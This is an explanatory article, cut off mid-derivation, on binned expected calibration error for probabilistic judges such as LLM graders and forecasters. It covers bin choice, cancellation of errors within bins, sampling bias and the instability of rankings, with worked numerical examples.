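# Binned calibration error: its flaws, and better ways to audit probabilistic judges

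## What is calibration, and how does binned ECE measure it?

A probabilistic judge is any person or system that reports a probability that a claim is true, an answer is correct or an event will happen. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain is an example. Two newer kinds are AI systems. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM, the type of system behind chatbots) that people use to grade or compare the outputs of AI systems. It might report an 80% probability that an answer to a chemistry question is correct. An AI forecaster reports probabilities for future events, such as a central bank cutting interest rates at its next meeting.

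One outcome is weak evidence about either number. A wrong chemistry answer, for example, is consistent with a report of 80%, which implies a one-in-five chance of error. Testing the judge requires many cases. We can collect all the answers to which it gave 80% and check whether about 80% of them were correct. The judge is calibrated if the same match holds at every value it uses, meaning that among the cases to which it gives probability p, a fraction p turn out true.

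Calibration matters because people act on the stated confidences. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), an inexpensive AI judge returns a verdict with a confidence, and the system accepts the confident verdicts and passes the uncertain ones to a stronger LLM judge. Suppose an operator sets the cut-off at 0.9 and expects one error in ten among the verdicts at that value. If only 75% of those verdicts are correct, the system accepts two and a half times as many errors among them as the operator expected.

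An LLM's probability can be obtained in more than one way. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes between the probabilities a model assigns to its output tokens (word fragments), the confidence it states when prompted, and behaviour such as hedging. A model can be well calibrated on its token probabilities but badly calibrated on its stated confidence, or the reverse. A calibration figure therefore describes a judge under one particular method of obtaining its confidence.

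### The true calibration error

Write $X$ for a case (say, a question with a proposed answer), $f(X)$ for the probability the judge reports, and $Y$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A judge is perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)] = f(X).$$

Because $Y$ is always 0 or 1, its average on the left side is how often the claim is true among the cases that receive a particular number.

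Calibration conditions on the reported probability rather than on the individual case, so it is a weaker requirement than it may sound. Suppose half the answers in a batch are certain to be right and the other half are right 60% of the time. A judge that reports 0.8 for every answer is calibrated on the batch, although 0.8 is the wrong probability for each one. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid counted this weakness as an advantage, because an evaluator can check calibration without settling what the "true" probability of rain on a given Tuesday was, or whether one exists.

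The calibration curve is the true frequency of the outcome as a function of the reported probability. For a calibrated judge it is the diagonal line on which the two are equal. If it rains on only 20% of the days for which a forecaster gives 30%, the curve at 0.3 has the value 0.2, which is ten points below the diagonal. Averaging the size of such gaps gives the true calibration error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)] - f(X)\,\bigr|.$$

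The outer average is over the population of cases, so a gap at a value the judge often uses counts more than an equal gap at one it rarely uses.

### Sorting predictions into bins

An evaluator must estimate the curve from a sample. When a judge uses only a few round values, the evaluator can count how often the event occurred at each one. But many AI systems produce numbers like 0.8137, each of which may occur only once in the data, so the observed frequency at that value can only be 0 or 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that an approximation is needed because confidence is continuous, and no finite sample is enough to compute the exact frequency at each value. Evaluators can approximate it by pooling predictions that lie close together.

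Expected calibration error (ECE) is what comes out. The evaluator starts from $n$ predictions with known outcomes and then does the following:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ intervals, the bins, and put each prediction into the bin that contains its reported probability.
2. In each bin $m$, compute the average reported probability $\bar{p}_m$ and the fraction of cases that turned out true, $\bar{y}_m$.
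3. Take the absolute difference between the two.
4. Multiply it by the bin's share of all predictions, $n_m/n$, and add up the results.

As a formula,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\bar{y}_m - \bar{p}_m\,\bigr|.$$

The meaning of "ECE" varies a little. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) defines ECE as the population quantity and treats the sum over bins as its approximation. It is safer to call the population quantity true calibration error and the estimate binned ECE (or plain ECE).

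The evaluator also has to choose the bin edges. Equal-width bins cover equal ranges of probability. With ten of them, the first runs from 0 to 0.1 and the next from just above 0.1 to 0.2. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) defines its bins this way for the confidence of LLMs. Equal-mass bins hold equal numbers of predictions. The evaluator sorts the predictions and cuts the list into $M$ equally long pieces, so the edges depend on the data. Since every bin then has the same weight, ECE is the plain average of the gaps. Wang's survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) lists this version as adaptive ECE. It suits predictions that cluster in a narrow range. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of software that detects cancer in tissue images, uses 15 equal-mass bins because equal-width bins can leave the high-confidence range empty when one class is much rarer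 than the other.

Two variants change how the gaps are combined. The squared version squares each gap instead of taking its absolute value, which gives large gaps more weight, and often takes the square root of the final result. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any single bin. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk applications, where the worst case may matter more than the average.

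### One hundred verdicts

Suppose an LLM judge gives verdicts on 100 answers and uses three levels of confidence. An answer key then shows which verdicts were correct.

| Reported probability | Verdicts | Correct | Observed frequency | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

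With ten equal-width bins, the three values fall in three different bins, and ECE is 0.06 + 0.00 + 0.02 = 0.08. On average, the reported probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by eight percentage points. The maximum version gives 0.15, and the squared version gives 0.4 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.011, or about 0.105 after taking the square root.

ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so it ignores the gap's direction. This judge is overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.55, and ECE adds the two gaps. In a signed average they would partly cancel, leaving a difference of only 0.04 between the mean reported probability (0.75) and the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in the data (0.71). Some evaluators also report the signed average because it shows whether a judge is overconfident or underconfident overall. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues,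 2026), a test of 15 LLMs, reports it as the "calibration gap".

### A fixed outcome or the chosen verdict

The literature uses the name ECE for two measures, which differ in what the outcome $Y$ stands for. In the first, $Y$ is whether an event specified in advance occurs, such as rain, a patient having the disease, or an answer being correct. The judge reports a probability from 0 to 1 for that event, and the evaluator compares it with how often the event occurs. *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015), which later papers cite for ECE, defines it this way, using the fraction of positive cases in each bin. In the second, the judge picks a verdict and reports its confidence that the verdict is right, so $Y$ is whether the verdict is right. Guo and colleagues define ECE this way, comparing average confidence with accuracy in each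 bin. In their example, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

With two options, one can convert the probability of a fixed outcome into a confidence in the chosen verdict. An LLM judge that gives probability 0.1 to "this answer is correct" has in effect chosen the verdict "incorrect" with confidence 0.9. But the conversion combines cases that were separate. Suppose a judge gives half of the answers 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and that all of the first group and 20% of the second are correct. As probabilities of a fixed outcome, both numbers are off by 0.1, so ECE is 0.1. After conversion, every verdict has confidence 0.9. The verdicts are right 100% of the time in the first group and 80% in the second, or 90% overall, so ECE is zero.

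With more than two options, confidence in the chosen verdict leaves out the probabilities the judge gives the other options. Suppose a judge compares two responses, A and B, and may also call a tie. In each of 100 comparisons it gives 0.6 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.1 to a tie, and the true results are 60 wins for A, 10 for B and 30 ties. Its chosen verdict, A, is right exactly 60% of the time, so ECE for the chosen verdict is zero, but its probability of a tie is 20 percentage points too low. Wang's survey separates full calibration, a condition on the whole list of probabilities, from the version that covers only the largest. It also describes a measure in between, classwise ECE, which computes the error for each option separately and averages the results. In this example, classwise ECE is (0 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.13.

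Which reading is right depends on how people use the probability. *JEV-as-a-Judge* takes the largest label probability as the judge's confidence, which is the relevant number for deciding whether to accept a verdict. Sometimes confidence in the chosen label is the only number available, as when ffrench-Constant and colleagues ask each model for one of four letters and a probability for that letter alone. For a forecaster, the probability of a fixed outcome is usually the natural reading, because a user who plans around a 10% chance of a flood needs that 10% to be right and has little use for the 90% confidence in "no flood".

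### From rain forecasts to neural networks

Calibration comes from meteorology. Attempts to quantify the uncertainty in weather forecasts began more than 75 years before *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984) reviewed them, and in 1965 the US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide. Such forecasts are convenient to study because the same people make them every day about the same kind of event. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American programmes that weather forecasters can produce reliable probabilities. "Reliability" was another word for calibration, which is why a plot of observed frequency against reported probability is called a reliability diagram.

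DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, defined calibration in a form close to the modern one. Each day, a forecaster announces a probability of rain chosen from a fixed, finite list. Let $\nu(x)$ be how often he announces the value $x$, and $\rho(x)$ how often it rains when he does. He is well calibrated if $\rho(x) = x$ for every value he uses. The true calibration error is the sum of $\nu(x)\,|\rho(x) - x|$ over the list, and it requires no bins because the forecaster's own rounding has already grouped the days. DeGroot and Fienberg also pointed out that a forecaster who announces the base rate every day is perfectly calibrated but "clearly useless" to anyone who knows the base rate. Similarly, the LLM judge in the example would have had an ECE of zero if it had reported the base rate, 0.71, all 100 times.

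Naeini and colleagues used ECE and MCE with ten bins to compare their new recalibration map with older ones. A recalibration map is a function fitted to data that converts reported probabilities into better calibrated ones. On one simulated data set, their method lowered the ECE of a simple classifier from 0.28 to 0.03.

Two years later, Guo and colleagues used ECE as their main measure in a study of neural networks. This version used 15 equal-width bins and the probability the network gave its chosen class. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, an old five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85%. A modern 110-layer network was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.53%. Temperature scaling, a recalibration map that divides the network's raw scores by a single fitted number before turning them into probabilities, reduced this to 1.26%. ECE was the common way to quantify miscalibration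 by the time *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) re-examined their finding.

### ECE in 2026

Moore and colleagues call binned ECE the most common measure of model calibration, and researchers keep applying it to new kinds of output. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) uses it for an LLM's confidence in the individual tokens of a translation, and *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for single claims. Both use ten bins. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends it to whole generated sequences. In November, *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reported it for a model's decisions under four equal-width binning rules and one equal-mass rule.

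ECE is appealing partly because it is a single number, which Guo and colleagues describe as more convenient than a reliability diagram. Their results for six recalibration methods on 19 combinations of data set and network fit into one table, whereas diagrams would have filled many pages. The inputs are also easy to obtain. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the standard calibration metrics need only a confidence score and a correctness judgment for each example, and most current benchmarks already supply both.

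ECE is also in units of probability, so a reader can interpret it directly. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and found ECEs between 0.474 and 0.846. The small model Gemma-3n-E4B had the highest ECE, with an average stated confidence of 0.875. If it was overconfident in every bin, its accuracy was the difference between those two figures, about 3%.

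Although these practices are common among people who study calibration, developers of large models mostly do not report it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They name OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report as an exception. They present their review as an illustration, not a full survey.

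Researchers who report ECE now rarely report it alone. *CALIBER* (2026), which studies the stated confidence of reasoning models, warns that a model can get a good ECE by predicting its average accuracy every time. It also reports the Brier score, the mean squared difference between reported probability and outcome, and AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use the Brier score as their main measure and ECE with ten equal-width bins as a secondary one, noting that ECE is sensitive to the number of bins.

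## How much does the score depend on the bins?

ECE depends on the number of bins partly because samples are small, so observed frequencies vary by chance. But even with unlimited data, the choice of bins could change the result.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose an LLM judge reports 0.62 for half of the answers it grades and 0.68 for the other half, but 42% of the first group and 88% of the second are correct. Every report is then off by 20 percentage points. Ten equal-width bins put both groups into the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, where the average report and the fraction of correct answers are both 0.65, so ECE is 0. Splitting that bin at 0.65 separates the groups and raises ECE to 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20.

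ECE takes absolute values only after averaging within each bin, and by then overconfidence at 0.62 has already offset underconfidence at 0.68.

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry et al., 2019) gives a more extreme case. A classifier makes 450 predictions with confidence 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with confidence 0.58, all correct. With ten bins, all the predictions fall in the same bin, where the average confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. With twenty bins, an edge at 0.55 separates the two groups, and the ECE is 0.465. Nixon and colleagues point out that when one model has a lower ECE than another, it is hard to tell whether it is better calibrated or whether more of its calibration errors cancel within bins.

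### Why binning can only hide error

With unlimited data, binned ECE is never higher than the true calibration error. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove this for both the absolute and the squared version. For the absolute version, the argument fits in one line. For any bin $I$,

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[Y - f(X) \mid f(X)\in I]\,\bigr| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)] - f(X)\bigr| \;\Big|\; f(X)\in I\Bigr].$$

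The left side is the gap that ECE uses for the bin, and the right side is the average size of the gaps at the individual values inside it. The absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values, and the two are equal only if no two gaps in the bin have opposite signs. Summing both sides over the bins, weighted by each bin's share, gives the result.

By the same reasoning, cutting existing bins into smaller ones either raises the population figure or leaves it unchanged. But using more bins can also lower the figure, because changing the number of bins usually moves the edges too. For the judge that reports 0.62 and 0.68, twelve equal-width bins have an edge at 0.667 and give an ECE of 0.20. Thirteen have edges at 0.615 and 0.692, so both groups share a bin again and ECE is 0.

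For any fixed set of bins, Kumar and colleagues construct a population in which the binned error is 0 but the true calibration error is at least 0.49. All the reports lie very close to 0.5. Within each bin, the event always happens for the lower reports and never for the higher ones, with the cutoff chosen so that the bin's overall frequency equals its average report. Every bin then looks perfectly calibrated, although each report is about 0.5 away from the true frequency at that value, which is either 1 or 0. Finer bins would expose the error in this population, but an evaluator does not know in advance how fine they need to be.

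Kumar and colleagues also looked for hidden error in a real image classifier, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They recalibrated the classifier on 20,000 images, used another 5,000 to place equal-mass bins, and measured the squared version of the error on 25,000 more. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and higher with finer bins, so they concluded that the true error was at least twice the 15-bin figure. Sampling noise may explain part of the rise, since narrower bins hold fewer images. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of images in ten categories, their comparison using the absolute version was inconclusive.

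### A jump that remains without bins

The true calibration error has a related defect that does not depend on the evaluator's bins. Suppose two questions are equally common, and the outcome is always 1 for the first and always 0 for the second. A judge that reports 0.5 for both is calibrated, so its error is 0. Now let it report 0.5 + ε for the first question and 0.5 − ε for the second, where ε is tiny. The true frequencies at these two values are 1 and 0, so the error is 0.5 − ε. A change in the tenth decimal place has moved the error from 0 to almost 0.5, even though both reports moved towards the truth. (Had they moved the other way, the error would be 0.5 + ε.)

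This is another example of cancellation. Calibration pools all cases that receive the same number, so tied reports act like a bin. If the reports differ even slightly, calibration no longer pools those cases.

*How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) works out where such jumps occur. When there are finitely many possible inputs, a jump requires at least two inputs to share a prediction. Such ties have measure zero, so predictions picked at random from a continuous range would almost surely not include one. The paper also shows that this result does not carry over to continuous data. Ties are hard to avoid there because a judge that turns a long essay into a single number will give many different essays the same number.

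For general data, the paper proves that the error is lower semicontinuous, which means that an arbitrarily small change to a judge's predictions can make its error jump up but not down. The risk applies to judges that give the same number to cases whose true probabilities lie on both sides of it. For example, the earlier judge gives 0.8 to every answer, although the true probabilities are 1 for half of them and 0.6 for the rest. If it instead gave 0.801 to the first half and 0.799 to the second, its error would jump from 0 to about 0.2. LLM judges that use only a few round numbers are constantly at risk of such jumps.

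Bins do not remove the jump. In the example with two questions, an even number of equal-width bins has an edge at 0.5, which separates the two reports and gives an ECE of about 0.5. An odd number puts both reports in the middle bin and gives an ECE of about 0. However, *How Flawed Is ECE?* found that binned ECE was stable on real image classifiers, so the example shows only that such jumps are possible. Continuous measures such as smooth calibration error do not have these jumps.

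### Rankings that change with the bins

Evaluators often use ECE to compare judges or recalibration maps. Changing the bins affects some systems' scores more than others, so it can change the result of the comparison.

Nixon and colleagues applied eight recalibration methods to one image classifier on CIFAR-10 and ranked the methods by calibration error with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. They computed the average rank correlation between these rankings, which is 1 if the order is always the same and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was 0.59 for measures with equal-mass bins and 0.37 for those with equal-width bins.

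They also ranked the eight methods under 32 versions of the error. Temperature scaling came first under standard ECE. Switching only to equal-mass bins dropped it to fifth and raised isotonic regression, a recalibration map that fits a non-decreasing step function, from fifth to second. The effect of the norm (absolute or squared gaps) depended on the version. Temperature scaling stayed first when standard ECE was switched to squared gaps, but the same switch moved one method from first to last in the version that computes the error separately for each class.

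These results come from one network and one data set. The methods probably also had similar scores, and rankings change easily when scores are close. Histogram binning, which replaces each report with the observed frequency in its bin, had already cut ECE from 0.024 to 0.007 on CIFAR-10. Nixon and colleagues recommend equal-mass bins and squared gaps, but their evidence for squaring is mixed. Measures with squared gaps agreed better with one another on two of three data sets, while rankings based on absolute gaps were more stable when the number of bins changed.

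In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025), changing only the number of bins reversed the relationship between calibration error and predictive quality across versions of a classifier. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) found that the ECE of temperature-scaled networks doubled with 100 bins and quintupled with 500, and that the 100-bin and 500-bin scores barely correlated. Much of that is probably noise, since 500 bins leave few cases in each.

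Large differences between systems usually survive. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* reports the following ECEs for a model's published confidences and for two recalibrated versions:

| Binning rule | Published | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 equal-width bins | 0.133 | 0.096 | 0.065 |
| 10 equal-width bins | 0.143 | 0.108 | 0.073 |
| 15 equal-width bins | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.085 |
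| 20 equal-width bins | 0.156 | 0.116 | 0.090 |
| 10 equal-mass bins | 0.141 | 0.105 | 0.091 |

The order is the same in every row, and the highest figure after recalibration (0.116) is below the lowest figure before it (0.133). The figures also rise, as they must, when the number of equal-width bins goes from 5 to 10 to 20, because each step cuts every bin in half.

Small differences in calibration error are less reliable, because they can depend on the number of bins. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence LLMs state with a confidence obtained by probing their internal states, using 842 questions. With 15 bins, stated confidence has a clearly lower error, 0.037 against 0.050, but with ten bins the two are nearly equal, at 0.033 and 0.034.

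### Room for the analyst

Someone who can choose the bins after seeing the data can influence the score. The seller of the judge that reports 0.62 and 0.68 could use ten bins and advertise an ECE of 0, while a competitor could use twelve and publish 0.20 for the same judge. Both would be following ordinary practice. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) write in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", on purpose or by accident. They consider this especially troubling when regulators want a universal standard for compliance.

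Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues draw their main evidence from an image classifier on ImageNet. In each of five categories, with about 1,300 images per category, the binned error varied enormously even when the number of bins changed modestly. On all 1.28 million images together, it stayed fairly stable between 8 and 1,024 bins, and they accept that it could be a decent measure there. Their version of the error weights each bin by its width instead of its number of cases. Sparse bins therefore count for more than in the usual ECE, which may exaggerate the swings.

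They conclude that binned errors are "unreliable and largely unusable" and recommend measures based on cumulative plots, which need no bins. Their result on the full data set supports the milder conclusion that the choice of bins matters much less when there are very many cases and the calibration curve is reasonably smooth. With less data, an evaluator can at least choose the binning rule before seeing the outcomes or publish the results under several rules.

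### A bound for smooth calibration curves

Cancellation within a bin requires the calibration curve to move from one side of the diagonal to the other inside that bin. If the curve cannot change quickly, narrow bins leave little room for this. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, turn the idea into a bound. They assume that the curve is $L$-Lipschitz, which means that when the reported probability changes by some amount, the true frequency changes by at most $L$ times as much. With $M$ equal-width bins, the difference between the true calibration error and its binned version in the population is then at most

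$$\frac{1+L}{M}.$$

Each bin has width $1/M$, so a report differs from the bin's average report by at most $1/M$, and the true frequency at that report differs from the bin's overall frequency by at most $L/M$. The gap at any single report is therefore within $(1+L)/M$ of the gap for the whole bin.

The guarantee is weak at the usual numbers of bins. With $L = 1$ and 15 bins, the hidden error could be as large as 0.13, which is more than many published ECEs. Guaranteeing a binning error of at most 0.01 would take 200 bins. For the judge that reports 0.62 and 0.68, the true frequency rises by 0.46 while the report rises by 0.06, so $L$ is at least 7.7. The bound with ten bins is then about 0.87, while the hidden error is 0.20.

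Using more bins lowers the bound but leaves fewer cases in each bin, which increases sampling error. Futami and Fujisawa find that the number of bins that best balances the two grows with the cube root of the number of cases, so an evaluator with eight times as much data should use about twice as many bins. Their bound for equal-mass bins has extra terms that depend on the sample size, because the sample determines where the bin edges fall.

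The bound is hard to apply mainly because nobody knows $L$. Kumar and colleagues note that evaluators cannot verify such smoothness assumptions in practice, and in their own construction the curve jumps from 1 to 0, so no value of $L$ satisfies the assumption. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) also states that the true calibration error cannot be estimated without assumptions.

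### Round numbers on the edge of a bin

Futami and Fujisawa also assume that reports are spread continuously over the range. Many LLM judges violate this assumption by repeatedly reporting values such as 0.8 and 0.9, which lie exactly on the edges of ten equal-width bins. Which bin they join depends on a convention. Kumar and colleagues close their equal-width bins on the right, as do Futami and Fujisawa, so 0.8 belongs with the reports between 0.7 and 0.8. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* closes them on the left, so 0.8 belongs with those between 0.8 and 0.9.

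Suppose a judge reports 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85 equally often, and the true frequencies are 0.65, 0.90 and 0.95. The judge is overconfident by 0.10 at 0.75 and underconfident by 0.10 at the other two values. If the bins are 0.1 wide and closed on the right, 0.75 and 0.80 share a bin and their errors cancel, so ECE is 0.033. If the bins are closed on the left, 0.80 shares a bin with 0.85 instead, no errors cancel, and ECE is 0.10. Rounding in computer arithmetic can make bin assignments inconsistent even under one convention. In standard double precision, 7 × 0.1 is slightly above 0.7, while 8 × 0.1 equals 0.8. Code that computes bin edges this way and closes bins on the left therefore puts a report of 0.7 in the bin below the edge, but a report of 0.8 in the bin above.

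Changing the number of bins can have a similar effect by moving a whole block of identical reports. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examines GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the model mostly states a confidence of 90, 95 or 100 out of 100. The model's ECE differs by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. If each bin includes its upper edge, 0.95 and 1.00 share the top bin when there are 10 bins but are separated when there are 20.

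Equal-mass bins do not solve the problem, because their edges can split a block of identical reports. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), switching from 15 equal-width bins to equal-mass bins raised the median ECE of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 from 0.073 to 0.123 and that of Sonnet 5 from 0.075 to 0.156. Both models state their confidence in a few round numbers. The median ECE of Jev, whose confidences are nearly continuous, changed only from 0.157 to 0.154. The paper describes the ordering of the models as stable, but Sonnet 5 went from less than half of Jev's error to slightly above it. The higher figures are not necessarily more accurate, because dividing identical reports among several bins adds chance differences between those bins.

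If a judge uses only a few values, the evaluator can avoid bin edges by giving each value its own bin, as DeGroot and Fienberg did when they grouped a forecaster's days. This eliminates binning error, so the only remaining uncertainty comes from the limited number of cases at each value.

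## Why does a perfectly calibrated judge score above zero?

Suppose a perfectly calibrated LLM judge gives a probability of 0.5 to ten answers. There is only about a 25% chance that exactly five of them are correct. Otherwise, the observed frequency differs from 0.5 by at least 0.1.

ECE ignores the direction of each miss, so chance errors in different bins add up instead of cancelling. The evaluator also uses the same outcomes to estimate the frequency in each bin and to score the judge against it. As *V-ECE* (2026) notes, this makes the result positive even for a perfectly calibrated model.

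### The size of the bias

Take a bin with $n_m$ cases, each of which is true with probability $p$, and a judge that reports $p$ for all of them. The observed frequency $\bar{y}_m$ has mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_m}$. Unless the bin is very small, $\bar{y}_m$ is roughly normally distributed, and a normal variable lies on average $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ (about 0.80) standard deviations from its mean. The expected gap is therefore

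$$\mathbb{E}\,|\bar{y}_m - p| \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi\, n_m}}.$$

With ten equal-mass bins, ECE is the plain average of ten such gaps. If all reports are near 0.5, a perfectly calibrated judge scores about 0.126 on 100 cases, 0.040 on 1,000 and 0.013 on 10,000. The approximation is close even for 100 cases, where the exact value is 0.123.

The bias also depends on the reports, because $p(1-p)$ is largest at 0.5. On 1,000 cases, a perfectly calibrated judge scores about 0.024 if its reports are all near 0.9, and about 0.040 if they are all near 0.5.

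### Samples of different sizes

Noise adds less to the score of a miscalibrated judge. If the true gap in a bin is large, chance widens the observed gap in some samples and narrows it in others, and the two effects nearly cancel. The table gives the expected ECE for three judges, using the same normal approximation with ten equal-mass bins and true frequencies near 0.5.

| Cases | Calibrated judge | Off by 0.05 everywhere | Off by 0.10 everywhere |
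|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.126 | 0.132 | 0.151 |
| 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.058 | 0.101 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.050 | 0.100 |

If one team tests the calibrated judge on 100 cases and another tests the worst judge on 10,000, the worst judge gets the better score, 0.100 against 0.126. Raw ECEs from samples of different sizes are therefore not comparable. Testing judges on the same 100 cases would not help much, because the average ECEs of a calibrated judge and one that is off by 0.05 differ by only 0.006.

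*The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows the effect in an LLM. It draws random subsets from WinoBias, a test for gender bias, and computes DeepSeek-8B's ECE on each. The mean ECE falls from 0.263 with 50 cases to 0.240 with 500. The drop is small because the model is badly miscalibrated. The same change in sample size would affect the ECE far more for a model with a true error of 0.02.

### More bins, more noise

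With $M$ equal-mass bins, each bin holds $n/M$ cases, so a calibrated judge's expected ECE is about $\sqrt{2p(1-p)M/(\pi n)}$. On 1,000 cases with reports near 0.5, it is 0.040 with 10 bins, 0.080 with 40 and 0.126 with 100. If every case has its own bin, each gap is the distance between a report near 0.5 and an outcome of 0 or 1, so ECE is about 0.5 no matter how much data there is.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove a general version of this for bins that narrow as the sample grows. If the number of cases per bin stays bounded over some range of scores, the expected error of a perfectly calibrated predictor stays above a fixed positive "noise floor", however large the sample. Extra data must therefore be used both to narrow the bins and to put more cases in each.

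Simulations in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* show what happens when only the number of bins, or only the number of cases per bin, grows with the sample size. With one bin for every 20 cases, the estimate of the squared error was too high at every sample size. With ten bins at every sample size, the estimate missed much of the error when the calibration curve oscillated quickly. Increasing the number of bins with the square root or cube root of the sample size eventually gave accurate estimates, but this took more data the more the curve oscillated.

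### Measuring the bias of ECE

Nobody knows the true calibration error of a real classifier, so its ECE cannot reveal how biased ECE is. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, got around this by simulating classifiers whose true error they could calculate. They started from the outputs of ten real image classifiers, covering four network designs and three data sets. For each classifier, they fitted one curve to the distribution of its confidences and another to how often its chosen class was right at each confidence. Together, the two curves determine the true calibration error. They then generated 1,000 artificial data sets of each size, computed ECE with 15 bins on each one, and compared the average with the true value. (They used the square root of the squared error throughout.)

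The simulated classifiers only roughly resemble the real ones. One network had an ECE of 6.7% on the real data and an average of 8.4% in simulation, while another had 23.1% and 19.7%, respectively.

Roelofs and colleagues found that ECE can be too high or too low. Noise raises it, and errors that cancel within a bin lower it, so it is too low when the bins are wide enough for errors to cancel and contain enough samples to keep noise small. The number of bins that gave the smallest bias grew with the sample size.

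The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated classifiers, which could get an ECE of about 2% with 5,000 cases. With 200 cases, a measured ECE of 12% could correspond to a true calibration error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed. Equal-mass bins consistently had less bias than equal-width bins. Image classifiers are usually very confident, so equal-width bins put most cases in the top bin and leave the lower bins nearly empty and very noisy.

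A separate simulation estimated how much data an evaluator needs to detect miscalibration, using a test that wrongly flags a perfectly calibrated classifier 5% of the time. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. Many evaluations of LLM judges use a few hundred graded answers, so they could easily miss an error of several percentage points.

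### A rule for choosing the number of bins

Roelofs and colleagues also propose a way to choose the number of bins from the data. They assume that the true frequency never falls as confidence rises, so any fall between neighbouring bins must be noise. The evaluator starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time until the observed frequency falls from one bin to the next, then computes ECE with the previous number of bins. Moore and colleagues use this rule, called the monotonic sweep, for all their calibration measurements on LLMs.

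The rule can fail badly if the assumption is false. Suppose a judge reports 0.62 for half of the answers and 0.68 for the other half, but 88% of the first group and only 42% of the second are correct. With two bins, the frequency of correct answers falls as the report rises, so the rule uses a single bin, where the average report and the overall frequency are both 0.65. ECE is then 0, although every report is 0.26 away from the frequency in its group.

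In the simulations, the fitted curves always rose with confidence, so the assumption was guaranteed to hold. The same applies to a test in which Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for each of the ten classifiers. The sweep picked the best method for seven classifiers and standard ECE did so for three, but the fitted curves determined which method counted as best.

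### Subtracting the noise

For the squared version of the error, an evaluator can estimate the bias and remove it. Let $q_m$ be the true frequency in bin $m$. The observed frequency is $q_m$ plus noise with mean zero and variance $q_m(1-q_m)/n_m$. If all the reports in the bin equal $\bar{p}_m$, squaring the gap and averaging over samples gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar{y}_m-\bar{p}_m)^2\bigr] = (q_m-\bar{p}_m)^2 + \frac{q_m(1-q_m)}{n_m}.$$

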